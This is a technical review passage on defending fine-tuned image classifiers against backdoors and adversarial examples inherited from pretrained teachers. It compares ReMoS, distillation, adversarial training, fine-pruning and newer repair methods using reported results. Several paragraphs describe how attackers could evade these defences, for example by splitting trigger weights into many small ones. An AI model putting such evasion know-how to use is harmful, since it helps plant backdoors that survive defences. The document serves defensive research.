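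The number of weights removed does seem to matter. On the page that accompanies the code, which has the same title as the paper, qibinhang (2023) reports stopping the competing method after it had removed different shares of ResNet18, from 30% to 70%. As the share grew, the DIR fell significantly while accuracy stayed stable overall. That method chooses weights differently, so ReMoS might not be able to remove as many without losing accuracy.

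The formula for weight coverage has a more specific weakness, because it adds the counts of the two neurons that the weight connects. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images. A weight from a neuron that never fires to one that fires on 900 images has a coverage of 900, the same as a weight between two neurons that each fire on 450. But the first weight carries no signal on any clean image and gets no gradient, while the second may be in regular use. A backdoor needs connections of the first kind, from a neuron that responds only to the trigger to one that the target class normally uses. Adding the counts gives such a connection a middling rank, so ReMoS may copy it. Taking the smaller of the two counts would rank it at the bottom.

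A backdoor that works by matching features, as in the original attack by Yao and colleagues, could be harder to remove. Its trigger produces features similar to the target's, so the later layers process it with weights that the student needs to recognise the target. ReMoS could then stop the backdoor only by resetting weights in the earlier layers, which turn the trigger into those features. Zhang and colleagues say they followed that attack's settings for their image backdoor, but they describe only a logo paired with wrong labels and no step that matches features. It is therefore unclear whether their relative DIR of 0.14 would hold for a backdoor that matches features.

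An attacker who knows about ReMoS could also avoid large weights. In a fully connected layer, she could replace one trigger neuron whose outgoing weight is 0.9 with nine copies whose outgoing weights are 0.1 each. The network would compute the same output, but each new weight would rank much lower in magnitude and be more likely to stay in the slice. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the method.

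## Training a fresh network from the teacher's features, and fine-tuning for robustness

ReMoS resets a small share of the teacher's weights. A developer can instead discard all of them and train a student from random weights, teaching it both to predict the correct labels and to produce internal features like the teacher's. This is a form of distillation. The student has no copied weights that could carry a backdoor, so anything it inherits has to come through the features.

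### DELTA: holding the features still while the weights move

Feature matching of this kind began as a way to raise accuracy. *DELTA* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that fine-tuning on a small dataset can move the weights far from their pretrained values and lose useful knowledge. An earlier remedy, L2-SP, penalises the distance between the student's weights and the teacher's. DELTA instead penalises the distance between the two networks' features, because networks with different weights can compute much the same thing.

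The student starts as a copy of the teacher, and training minimises

Σ_i L(x_i, y_i) + α · Σ_i Σ_j W_ij · ‖F_j(x_i) − F*_j(x_i)‖² + β · ‖w_new‖²

Here L is the ordinary loss on image x_i with label y_i. F_j and F*_j are the student's and the teacher's feature maps in channel j, and w_new stands for the weights of the new output layer, which the teacher doesn't have. The constants α and β set the strength of each penalty.

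The factor W_ij determines how closely channel j has to match the teacher's on image i. To compute it, the developer first trains a new output layer on top of the frozen teacher. She then switches off one channel at a time and records how much the loss rises. A softmax turns these increases into positive weights. If switching off three channels raises the loss by 2, 0.5 and 0, their weights are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Channels that help with the new task therefore have to stay close to the teacher's, while the others are freer to change.

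Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-101 and another image network, repeating each run five times. The ResNet-101 accuracies were:

| Dataset | Frozen features | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | DELTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor scenes | 80.4% | 83.7% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Dog breeds | 84.7% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Birds | 61.5% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Food | 64.3% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.3% |

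DELTA beat ordinary fine-tuning by one to five points, but L2-SP came close to DELTA on every dataset. Li and colleagues also measured how far each convolutional filter moved from its starting value, and about 90% of filters moved further under DELTA than under L2-SP.

For security, the features seem to matter more than how far the weights move during training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, students trained with DELTA inherited more adversarial weakness than fine-tuned ones.

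### What a random start blocks

DELTA-R keeps the feature matching but starts the student from random weights. This should work well against simple backdoors. Suppose a neuron in the teacher responds only to the trigger. It outputs zero on all the developer's clean images, so a student trained to match it on those images learns to output zero. The training gives the student no information about the trigger, and the student, unlike a fine-tuned one, doesn't inherit the neuron's weights. The protection is weaker if the neuron also responds slightly to ordinary images, and attackers have designed backdoors that survive distillation.

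Adversarial weakness is harder to keep out, because it doesn't depend on silent neurons. Recall the attack in which the attacker alters a cat image x′ until the teacher's features for it resemble those of a dog image x_d. Write s for the student's features and t for the teacher's. By the triangle inequality,

‖s(x′) − s(x_d)‖ ≤ ‖s(x′) − t(x′)‖ + ‖t(x′) − t(x_d)‖ + ‖t(x_d) − s(x_d)‖

The attacker makes the middle term small by using the public teacher. Distillation makes the last term small, and often the first. If all three are small, the student's features for the altered cat are close to its features for the dog, and the student will probably classify the cat as a dog.

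Suppose the features of typical cats and dogs are 10 units apart, and the attacker alters a cat image so that its features in the teacher are within 2 units of a dog's. If the student's features differ from the teacher's by 0.5 on each image, the altered cat is within 3 units of the dog in the student. If they differ by 4 on each image, the altered cat could be up to 10 units from the dog, and the attack may well fail.

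The first term leaves some room for a defence because distillation compares the two networks only on ordinary images, and x′ isn't one. A student with different weights can match the teacher on ordinary images but respond differently to the attacker's small changes. If the student starts as a copy, it responds like the teacher from the outset, and the matching penalty discourages it from drifting away. A student that starts from random weights may learn other ways to compute similar features, although the more exactly it has to match them, the fewer ways there are.

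### Renofeation: imitation with noise

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2021) try to keep the accuracy gained from feature matching without matching the teacher's features so closely. They first show that Rezaei and Liu's penultimate-layer attack, designed for students with only a retrained output layer, also fools students fine-tuned end to end. Networks trained from random weights without a teacher resist the attack much better, but are often much less accurate.

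Their method has four parts. The student starts from random weights instead of the teacher's, and the feature-matching loss recovers accuracy that a small dataset can't provide alone. Dropout switches off random parts of the student's internal features at each training step. Weight averaging combines the weights from many points late in training into one network, which usually classifies new images somewhat better than the network from any single point.

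Dropout does two things to the matching. It adds random error to the student's features, so the match can't become exact during training. It also changes which solutions the training favours. Suppose that a neuron adds up signals a_i through weights w_i, and that dropout keeps each signal with probability p and scales the survivors by 1/p so that the average stays the same. The random variation in the sum is then

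variance = ((1 − p)/p) · Σ_i w_i² · a_i²

With p = 0.9, a neuron's variance is about 0.11 if it gets 1 from a single channel, but about 0.011 if it gets 0.1 from each of ten channels. Training therefore pushes the student towards features that combine many weak cues, even if the teacher relies on a few strong ones. Someone who designs an attack using the teacher would then exploit cues that matter less to the student. This is only a plausible explanation of why the noise helps, since the formula doesn't show which cues an attack uses.

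Experiments that change one part at a time roughly show what each contributes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, feature matching recovered part of the accuracy that students lose by starting from random weights. The clearest evidence on dropout comes from Qi and colleagues' rerun, where dropout nearly halved the inherited errors of ordinary fine-tuned ResNet18 students. Those students started with all of the teacher's weights, so dropout can reduce inherited errors even without a random start.

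In Chin and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, attacks computed on the teacher succeeded 66% of the time after fine-tuning and 4.4% of the time after Renofeation, averaged over their datasets. The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.07, compared with 0.22 for ReMoS on the same network in its own paper. Qi and colleagues also measured 66% for fine-tuned ResNet-50 students, which gives some support to the fine-tuning figure. Chin and colleagues call Renofeation's accuracy on ordinary images competitive with fine-tuning.

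Zhang and colleagues disagree about the accuracy. In their experiments, DELTA-R and Renofeation were both more accurate than training from scratch but less accurate than fine-tuning. Both methods also did worse on ResNet50 than on the smaller ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues suggest the larger network is harder to train on a small dataset.

The training schedules may explain much of the disagreement.

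| | Chin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training | 90,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | 30,000 further steps | within the same 30,000 steps |

Zhang and colleagues say they chose settings that give the best accuracy, but they fixed training at 30,000 steps for every method. This favours methods that start from the teacher's weights, because their students have less to learn. The higher learning rate may make up for some of the missing steps, though it can also make the final weights less precise. The comparison is fair for equal amounts of training, but it is a poor guide to how accurate Renofeation can get with longer training.

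A developer who can train for about four times as many steps may therefore lose less accuracy than Zhang and colleagues report. They also object that the method needs complicated settings and works only for convolutional networks.

### A student's own weakness

The 4.4% applies to attacks computed on the teacher and doesn't measure how the student would fare against direct attacks. An attacker might steal the student's weights, extract them from a phone app, or estimate the student's gradients by sending it many queries. These attacks don't depend on the student resembling the teacher.

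A network trained without a teacher can still be defenceless against a direct attack. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, trained a large image network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on test images was 95.01%, but fell to 0.00% under a direct attack that could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 78.84% to 0.00%.

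So a low inheritance rate can mean simply that the student's weaknesses are in different places from the teacher's. That is still useful if the attacker can only study the teacher. Protection against direct attacks is a stronger property and, for the same size of change, covers attacks computed on the teacher too:

accuracy under the worst allowed change ≤ accuracy on inputs computed on the teacher

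The inequality holds because a change computed on the teacher is one of the allowed changes. But it requires the true worst case, which a test can search for but may not find. Shafahi and colleagues note that many defences looked effective until researchers tried stronger attacks.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training, the main defence against direct attacks, makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It solves

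min over θ of Σ_i [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of l(x_i + δ, y_i; θ) ]

where θ is the network's weights, l is the loss, δ is the change to an image and ε is the largest change allowed. The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the limit, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

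Shafahi and colleagues report that with this training, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.84% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.25%, almost eight points lower than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was 22.76% under attack and 59.87% on clean images, a loss of 19 points on clean images.

The method is a poor fit for the typical student. Each training step needs several extra passes through the network, which can multiply the training time by ten or more. The method also needs more data than ordinary training, and large networks, which tend to resist attacks better, overfit badly on small datasets.

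### Starting from a robust teacher

One way to avoid these drawbacks is to start from a teacher that has already had adversarial training, since the student can inherit the teacher's resistance to attack.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested which layers of a robust network its robustness depends on. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the deepest ones to random values and retrained those on ordinary images. When they retrained only the last layers, robustness held and even rose slightly, but it dropped suddenly as they reset more blocks. Resetting weights therefore removes good properties as well as bad ones, so a developer who starts from a robust teacher has a reason to keep more of its weights.

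They then froze everything except the output layer and trained that layer on ordinary images from a new task. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 in the first two rows and by at most 5 in the others, where the teacher was trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Teacher's data | Student's data | Teacher's training | Clean | Under attack |
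| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 68.88% | 15.21% |

When the teacher was trained on ImageNet, robustness lowered clean accuracy by only two to four points. The robust ImageNet teacher resisted the same attack on about 27% of images, so the CIFAR-10 student inherited most of its robustness. But when Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10, it reached 53.11% accuracy under attack, more than twice the student's, although its clean accuracy was considerably lower.

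They also claim that a transferred student can match an adversarially trained one. They split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained the teacher on one set. Averaged over tests on both sets, the students reached 61.72% accuracy on clean images and 20.51% under attack. A network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-100 reached 59.87% and 22.76%. This comparison favors the transferred students, because each of them chose among 50 classes while the other network chose among 100.

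The case for a frozen robust teacher is stronger when data are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class and compared this approach with adversarial fine-tuning, in which the whole student trains on adversarial examples from the new task. With very few images, the frozen teacher gave better results on both clean and attacked images. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust student, but the frozen teacher still gave higher clean accuracy and took about a third of the time.

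A single new output layer can't adapt much. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 88.84% accuracy on its own training images. Adding a hidden layer raised this to 100% but did not improve accuracy on new images.

Training the whole student on ordinary images adapts it better but tends to reduce its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues limit this loss with lifelong learning, a family of methods that train a network on a new task while limiting how much it forgets of the old one. For a robust CIFAR-100 model, this added about two points of clean accuracy and preserved robustness. Like DELTA, the approach aims to keep the student behaving like its teacher while its weights change, so whether it helps security depends on whether the teacher's behaviour is worth keeping.

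### What a robust teacher leaves open

A robust teacher also makes the feature-matching attack harder. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that adjusting an image until its features in a robust network match those of a target image makes it look roughly like the target, which doesn't happen with an ordinary network. An attacker who wants a cat to have a dog's features would therefore have to make it look more like a dog, but the attack depends on people still seeing an ordinary cat.

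This protection covers small changes to a real image. Rezaei and Liu's attack on face recognition starts from a blank image and does not have to stay close to a photograph, so adversarial training within a small limit gives no guarantee against it.

Backdoors are a more serious gap. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore slight changes to every pixel, whereas a trigger can be a conspicuous patch in one corner. Someone can also plant a backdoor in a robust teacher before publishing it. Freezing the teacher's layers then preserves the backdoor, as it did in Yao and colleagues' tests. Inheriting robustness therefore requires a developer to trust the teacher, and lack of trust is the reason for resetting its weights.

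### Keeping robustness through fine-tuning

Later work combines the two ideas by starting from a robust teacher and continuing adversarial training on the student's task. *TWINS* (2023) found that existing methods for retaining a robust teacher's resistance during fine-tuning couldn't substantially improve that resistance. Its method keeps the feature statistics from robust pretraining while the weights adapt to the new data. It also makes the gradients larger without making them noisier, so the student's weights move away from their starting point sooner and the student overfits less to the adversarial examples.

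On average over five datasets, TWINS improved clean accuracy by 2.18 points and accuracy under attack by 1.21 points over standard adversarial training. Compared with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that explicitly balances the two kinds of accuracy, the gains were 1.46 and 0.69 points. These gains are small, but TWINS improved both scores, whereas adversarial training normally gives up some of one to improve the other.

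More recent methods try to reduce the cost by training fewer weights. Many of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + α · A · B

A and B are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W₀, and α scales the correction. Adversarial training changes only A and B.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this to CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using only a few examples of each class. It reports significantly better resistance than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning to PGD and to a simpler one-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) trains even less of the model. It freezes the whole encoder, which turns an input into features, and adjusts only the small projection layers that follow it.

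This second design keeps the encoder frozen, so it can't stop an attack that matches the encoder's features exactly, but it can help when small changes allow only an imperfect match.

Low-rank corrections also seem to limit how robust a model can become. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, report that adversarial training with LoRA produces notably less robust models than adversarial training of all the weights. They found that the gradients from adversarial examples are concentrated in a small subset of the weights. Their method, SAFT, trains only the weights with the strongest such gradients.

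SAFT updates about 5% of the weights. It outperformed the LoRA-based methods on clean and adversarial inputs across several architectures and datasets. Its robustness approached or exceeded that of full adversarial training.

ReMoS resets a small set of large weights that are rarely used on the student's data. SAFT instead trains a small set of weights that strongly affect the loss on adversarial inputs, and freezes about 95% of the teacher. A backdoor neuron that is inactive on the student's data would normally have weak gradients, so SAFT would probably freeze its weights, and weight decay would no longer slowly shrink them. The student could therefore become much harder to attack directly but still respond to a trigger planted in its teacher.

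## Pruning and repairing the copied network

A developer can also copy the whole teacher and try to remove the defect from the copy. Most research on this concerns backdoors in image classifiers and uses a different test from those described so far. Researchers usually plant a backdoor in a classifier, then give the defender the classifier and a small clean sample of its training data, often 5%. They compare the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair. The classes stay the same throughout, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a teacher for a new task would have to repair the student afterwards, or repair the teacher first with data she may not have.

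### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced the oldest of these methods. It relies on the observation that, in backdoored networks, triggered inputs strongly activate some channels that clean inputs barely activate. The defender runs her clean images through the network and records the mean activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. She removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks the accuracy after each removal. When accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, she stops and fine-tunes the remaining network on the same clean images.

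Suppose the layer has five channels with mean clean activations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.9, and the third jumps to 5 when the trigger is present. Removing the first two channels changes nothing. Removing the third breaks the backdoor and hardly affects ordinary images, because its activation on them averages only 0.02. Removing the fourth lowers accuracy. The defender sees only the clean averages, so she can't tell which removal broke the backdoor. She has to keep removing channels until accuracy drops and hope that the backdoor's channels were less active on clean images than the useful ones.

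Liu and colleagues found these three phases in a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, a speech recogniser with a noise pattern and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. The backdoors broke only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. When they stopped at a 4% loss in clean accuracy, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack has no target class, so its figure measures lost accuracy on signs with the sticky note.

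Pruning fails if the backdoor uses channels that the normal task also needs, because the defender can't remove them. Liu and colleagues built an attack that concentrates backdoor and normal behaviour in the same channels, and added the fine-tuning step in response. Fine-tuning can change these shared channels because they are active on clean images, as the gradient argument in the first section explains. Pruning removes channels that are inactive on clean images, which fine-tuning can't change. In the best case, the combination reduced the ASR to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

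Fine-tuning is the weaker half of fine-pruning. An active channel does get gradients, but training on clean images doesn't push it to stop responding to the trigger. In *TARE*, a study mainly of how to measure lost accuracy, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning removed BadNets, whose trigger is a small patch, in all eleven runs. They also tried fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a distillation method on 23 models with four other backdoors, and only one of the 69 attempts succeeded. These four spread their triggers over the whole image, for instance as a faint overlay or a reflection, so they probably use ordinary channels more than a patch does.

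### What the ReMoS comparison tested

Zhang and colleagues' magnitude-pruning baseline did little against image backdoors and nothing against adversarial images. They cite fine-pruning as its source, but fine-pruning removes the least active channels, while the baseline removes the smallest individual weights.

We can infer little about fine-pruning from these results. A channel that responds only to the trigger has a low mean activation on clean images, so fine-pruning removes it early. Its weights may well be large, in which case magnitude pruning would keep them. The adversarial result is even less relevant, because Liu and colleagues designed fine-pruning for backdoors and made no claim about adversarial examples. ReMoS is closer to fine-pruning than the baseline is. ReMoS and fine-pruning both look for parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data, although ReMoS counts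 how often a neuron fires and fine-pruning averages how strongly.

The ReMoS experiments left open whether removing large weights would work without measuring how often the data use them. Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) offers some evidence, because it uses no data and removes the channels whose large weights could amplify a signal the most. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested CLP on ResNet18 against six backdoors, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On five of them, the ASR fell from nearly 100% to an average of 15%, and accuracy fell from about 94% to 89%. On the sixth, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Large weights therefore help locate backdoors, but not reliably. CLP is only a rough stand-in for the missing ReMoS baseline, because it removes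 whole channels and doesn't retrain the network.

### Channels that grow back

Liu and colleagues prune a channel by removing it from the layer, so fine-tuning can't restore its weights. Setting the channel's weights to zero may be easier to program and leaves the network's shape unchanged, but fine-tuning can make them nonzero again unless the code holds them at zero.

Whether a pruned channel recovers during fine-tuning depends on the network. In a plain layer with no shortcut, a ReLU channel that has lost all its incoming weights usually stays empty, as with ReMoS. In ResNet18 and similar networks, a shortcut adds an earlier layer's output to that of the last convolutional layer, which is the layer fine-pruning targets. The sum can be positive even if the filter is all zeros, in which case error flows back to the filter and its weights start to grow at the first step. Batch normalisation,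 which rescales each channel to a fixed spread, can speed this up. Once the standard deviation of the channel's output is well above about 0.003 (the square root of a small constant in the usual formula), the rescaling brings the output up to that fixed spread.

A pruned channel whose weights grow back during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily restore the backdoor. If the defender zeroed the filter that detects the trigger, fine-tuning learns the new weights from clean images, which don't contain the trigger. Zeroing only the detector's outgoing weights is riskier, because the detector remains and any outgoing weight that grows back reconnects it. If the detector fires faintly on a few clean images of the attacker's target class, training on those images strengthens its link to that class, which the backdoor relies on.

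ReMoS doesn't hold its reset weights at zero either. This doesn't invalidate its results, because Zhang and colleagues measured inheritance after training, when any regrowth had already happened. But the results don't show whether the low DIR depends on the weights staying near zero. Rerunning the method with those weights held at zero would help to settle this, and would also show whether the student is likely to stay safe if its owner later trains it on more data.

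Reported results for fine-pruning also vary widely. Iwahana and colleagues report that the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an attack success rate of 100% after fine-pruning. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.17% for the same type of backdoor and dataset, with the same share of clean data. Peng, Yang and colleagues used a slightly different version of ResNet18 and poisoned 5% of the training images instead of 10%. But Xu and colleagues also poisoned 10%, and fine-pruning worked every time. The cause of the gap is unknown, and a single figure for fine-pruning may reflect a particular implementation more than the method itself.

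### Making fine-tuning reach the backdoor

Three methods from 2021 to 2023 try to use clean data to identify or change the weights that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Researchers now use them mostly as baselines.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang proposed in 2021, looks for channels that do damage when someone disturbs them slightly. A backdoor channel has a strong path to the target class, so a small boost to its weights or bias can push ordinary images into that class. ANP gives each channel a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

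min over m of [ α · L(m, 0) + (1 − α) · max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(m, δ) ]

where L(m, δ) is the loss on clean images when the masks are m and δ disturbs the channels' weights and biases. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of channels that a disturbance can exploit. The defender then removes the channels with the lowest values.

FT-SAM (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps every channel and changes the training step. Its aim is to enlarge the small gradients of a network that already fits its clean data. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique behind FT-SAM, first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

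w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε̂)

Here ε̂ is the harmful move and η is the learning rate. The errors are larger at the displaced point, so the gradients are too. FT-SAM also allows larger moves for larger weights, because its designers observed that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights.

Feature shift tuning (FST), from Min and colleagues in 2023, was a response to backdoors planted with few poisoned images, which fine-tuning often fails to remove. It replaces the final classifier with random weights and trains the whole network on

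L(clean data) + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩

where w is the new classifier, w_old is the old one and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The second term falls as the new classifier points away from the old one, and a fixed length for w stops it from falling without limit. The earlier layers have to produce different features to suit the new classifier, which gives fine-tuning a reason to change them. A developer who builds a student replaces the output layer anyway, but nothing in ordinary fine-tuning stops the new layer from using the old features in much the same way.

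### Supplying the missing signal

Newer methods estimate what the trigger does inside the network. Iwahana and colleagues use trigger-activated change, the difference between a neuron's activation on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. A defender can't measure this change without the trigger, so they estimate it in the penultimate layer by assuming that the change there is small but enough to move any image into the target class.

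For each class k, they find the smallest single shift s that moves every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + x̂_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and image i

where x̂_i is the image's features and w_j is the output layer's weights for class j. This is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the best answer. With only two classes it is easy to do by hand. If the hardest image favours the other class by a score of 6, and w_k − w_j has length 3, the smallest shift has length 2.

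Planting a backdoor pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean images, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues express each shift's length in standard deviations from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the shortest shift was 1.48 below average in a clean model and between 2.35 and 2.92 below in the backdoored ones. They set the cut-off for flagging a class at 2.0. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the shortest shift in a clean model was 2.45 below average, so they raised the cut-off to 3.5. A developer would need to know roughly how clean models behave on her data to choose the cut-off.

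The repair fine-tunes the network to give the correct label both with and without the shift. Clean images alone provide no gradient for the outgoing weights of silent neurons. The shift artificially activates these neurons, so fine-tuning corrects the weights connecting them to the output layer.

The table gives averages over six backdoors on ResNet18, with 5% of the training data available for repair. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs. SAU, an earlier method, trains the network on adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored model and the version under repair.

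| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 93.73% | 99.71% | 94.23% | 98.95% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.48% | 19.57% | 94.83% | 65.36% |
| ANP | 89.88% | 49.34% | 84.20% | 59.39% |
| FST | 93.44% | 39.93% | 89.68% | 35.53% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 94.57% | 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% | 92.85% | 0.09% |
| Reconstructed shift | 92.24% | 2.43% | 93.94% | 2.39% |

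Iwahana and colleagues' method is the only one with a low attack success rate (ASR) and little lost accuracy on both datasets. However, FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures on CIFAR-10, and SAU had a lower ASR on GTSRB. SAU also scored higher on GTSRB on the combined rating that Iwahana and colleagues use, although they describe their method's rating there as substantially higher than the competition's.

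The averages also don't show how much the older methods' results vary between backdoors. On CIFAR-10, ANP cut the ASR below 3% for three backdoors and left it above 90% for the other three. The new method balances the two parts of its training loss with a constant, which Iwahana and colleagues set to 0.5, 2.0 or 0.1 depending on the dataset. A developer without the trigger can't measure ASR, so she would have little to guide her choice of constant.

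*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) also uses directions in feature space. The method averages the features of each class and draws a vector from each average to that of the target class. During fine-tuning, it penalises images whose features move along that vector. The paper focuses on naturally occurring triggers, such as sunglasses, tattoos and masks on faces, and describes its defence as the first against them. Liu and colleagues had already removed a sunglasses backdoor in 2018, but they pasted the same pair onto every face. The newer tests are harder because they include photographs of celebrities wearing many different pairs.

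### Masks that work in both directions

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) returns to pruning. It proposes that a correct mask should remove the backdoor and keep the normal task, while its inverse should keep the backdoor and remove the normal task. Few channels serve only one purpose, so each channel also gets a selection value s, which sets how far both versions of the network may share it. Once training has pushed the mask towards a clear choice, the fraction of a channel's signal that passes through is as follows:

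| Channel assigned to | With the mask | With the inverse mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal task | 1 | s |
| Backdoor | s | 1 |

Both versions keep the channel if s is close to 1, but only one keeps it if s is close to 0.

Training first finds the channels that the normal task needs, then alternates between two steps. The first step alters clean images until the original network and the inverse-masked network give them the same wrong label. The inverse-masked network lacks the main channels for the normal task, so these alterations tend to exploit the backdoor. The second step adjusts the masks so that the pruned network labels the altered images correctly.

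Dunnett and colleagues tested eight backdoors on four architectures and three datasets, varying the poisoning rate across three levels and the number of clean images per class available to the defender. The table gives medians, in percent. "Accuracy lost" is relative to the unrepaired model. The recovery gap measures how far the repaired model falls short of giving triggered images their correct labels, so lower is better.

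| Method | Clean images per class | Accuracy lost | ASR | Recovery gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | 2 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 66.5 |
| ANP | 2 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 65.8 |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 55.3 |
| SAU | 2 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 57.7 |
| Invertible masks | 2 | 17.3 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 36.7 |
| ANP | 100 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 56.9 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
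| SAU | 100 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 37.1 |
| Invertible masks | 100 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.2 |

With two images per class, invertible masks removed far more of the backdoor than the older pruning methods did. They also lost 17.3% accuracy, against 3.2% for fine-pruning, a large difference that Dunnett and colleagues call marginal. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM was better on all three measures. The case for invertible masks is therefore strongest when clean data are very scarce, which is common for someone building a student model. The method worked only partly on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It reduced the median ASR to below 7% for two of the three backdoors tested there, but the third stayed at around 70%.

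The ASRs in this research can't be compared directly with the DIRs reported for ReMoS, because DIR also counts triggered images that get a wrong label other than the attacker's class. With two images per class, SAU left an ASR of only 1.9% but a recovery gap of 57.7, because many triggered images no longer went to the attacker's class but were still misclassified. A repaired model with an ASR of 2% therefore isn't necessarily safer than a ReMoS student with a DIR of 10%.

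### Mixing a network with its own reordered copy

Peng and colleagues use a symmetry of neural networks instead of looking for the backdoor. Reordering the channels of one layer doesn't change the function a network computes, as long as the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. They copy the backdoored network and reorder the copy's channels so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still contains the backdoor and gives the same outputs.

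They then connect the two networks by a curve through the space of possible weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ_A + 2t(1 − t) · θ_M + t² · θ_B

θ_A is the original, θ_B is the reordered copy and θ_M is a third set of weights, which they train on clean images so that networks along the curve work well. They choose t = 0.4, which gives a mixture of 36% original, 48% trained weights and 16% copy. Mixing mismatched channels disrupts both the normal task and the backdoor. The clean images help θ_M rebuild the normal task, but they contain nothing to rebuild the backdoor.

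The result is not accurate enough to use, so in a second stage they reorder it to match the original as closely as possible, train another curve between the two and again take the point at 0.4. They run both stages three times. Each curve takes 200 passes through the clean data, for a total of 1,200. When the clean data is 5% of the training set, this equals 60 passes through the full set, much more work than ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset.

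The table shows results with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. "Blended" is a backdoor that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and ImageNet100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset and backdoor | No repair | Fine-pruning | ANP | FT-SAM | Weight symmetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.14%, 74.73% | 92.59%, 2.29% | 85.82%, 0.04% | 92.39%, 1.57% | 90.71%, 1.26% |
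| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.76%, 94.88% | 92.92%, 69.74% | 89.69%, 60.52% | 93.00%, 49.36% | 91.12%, 12.46% |
| ImageNet100, BadNets | 84.56%, 99.86% | 83.10%, 9.58% | 79.48%, 93.64% | 83.88%, 24.14% | 78.06%, 0.14% |
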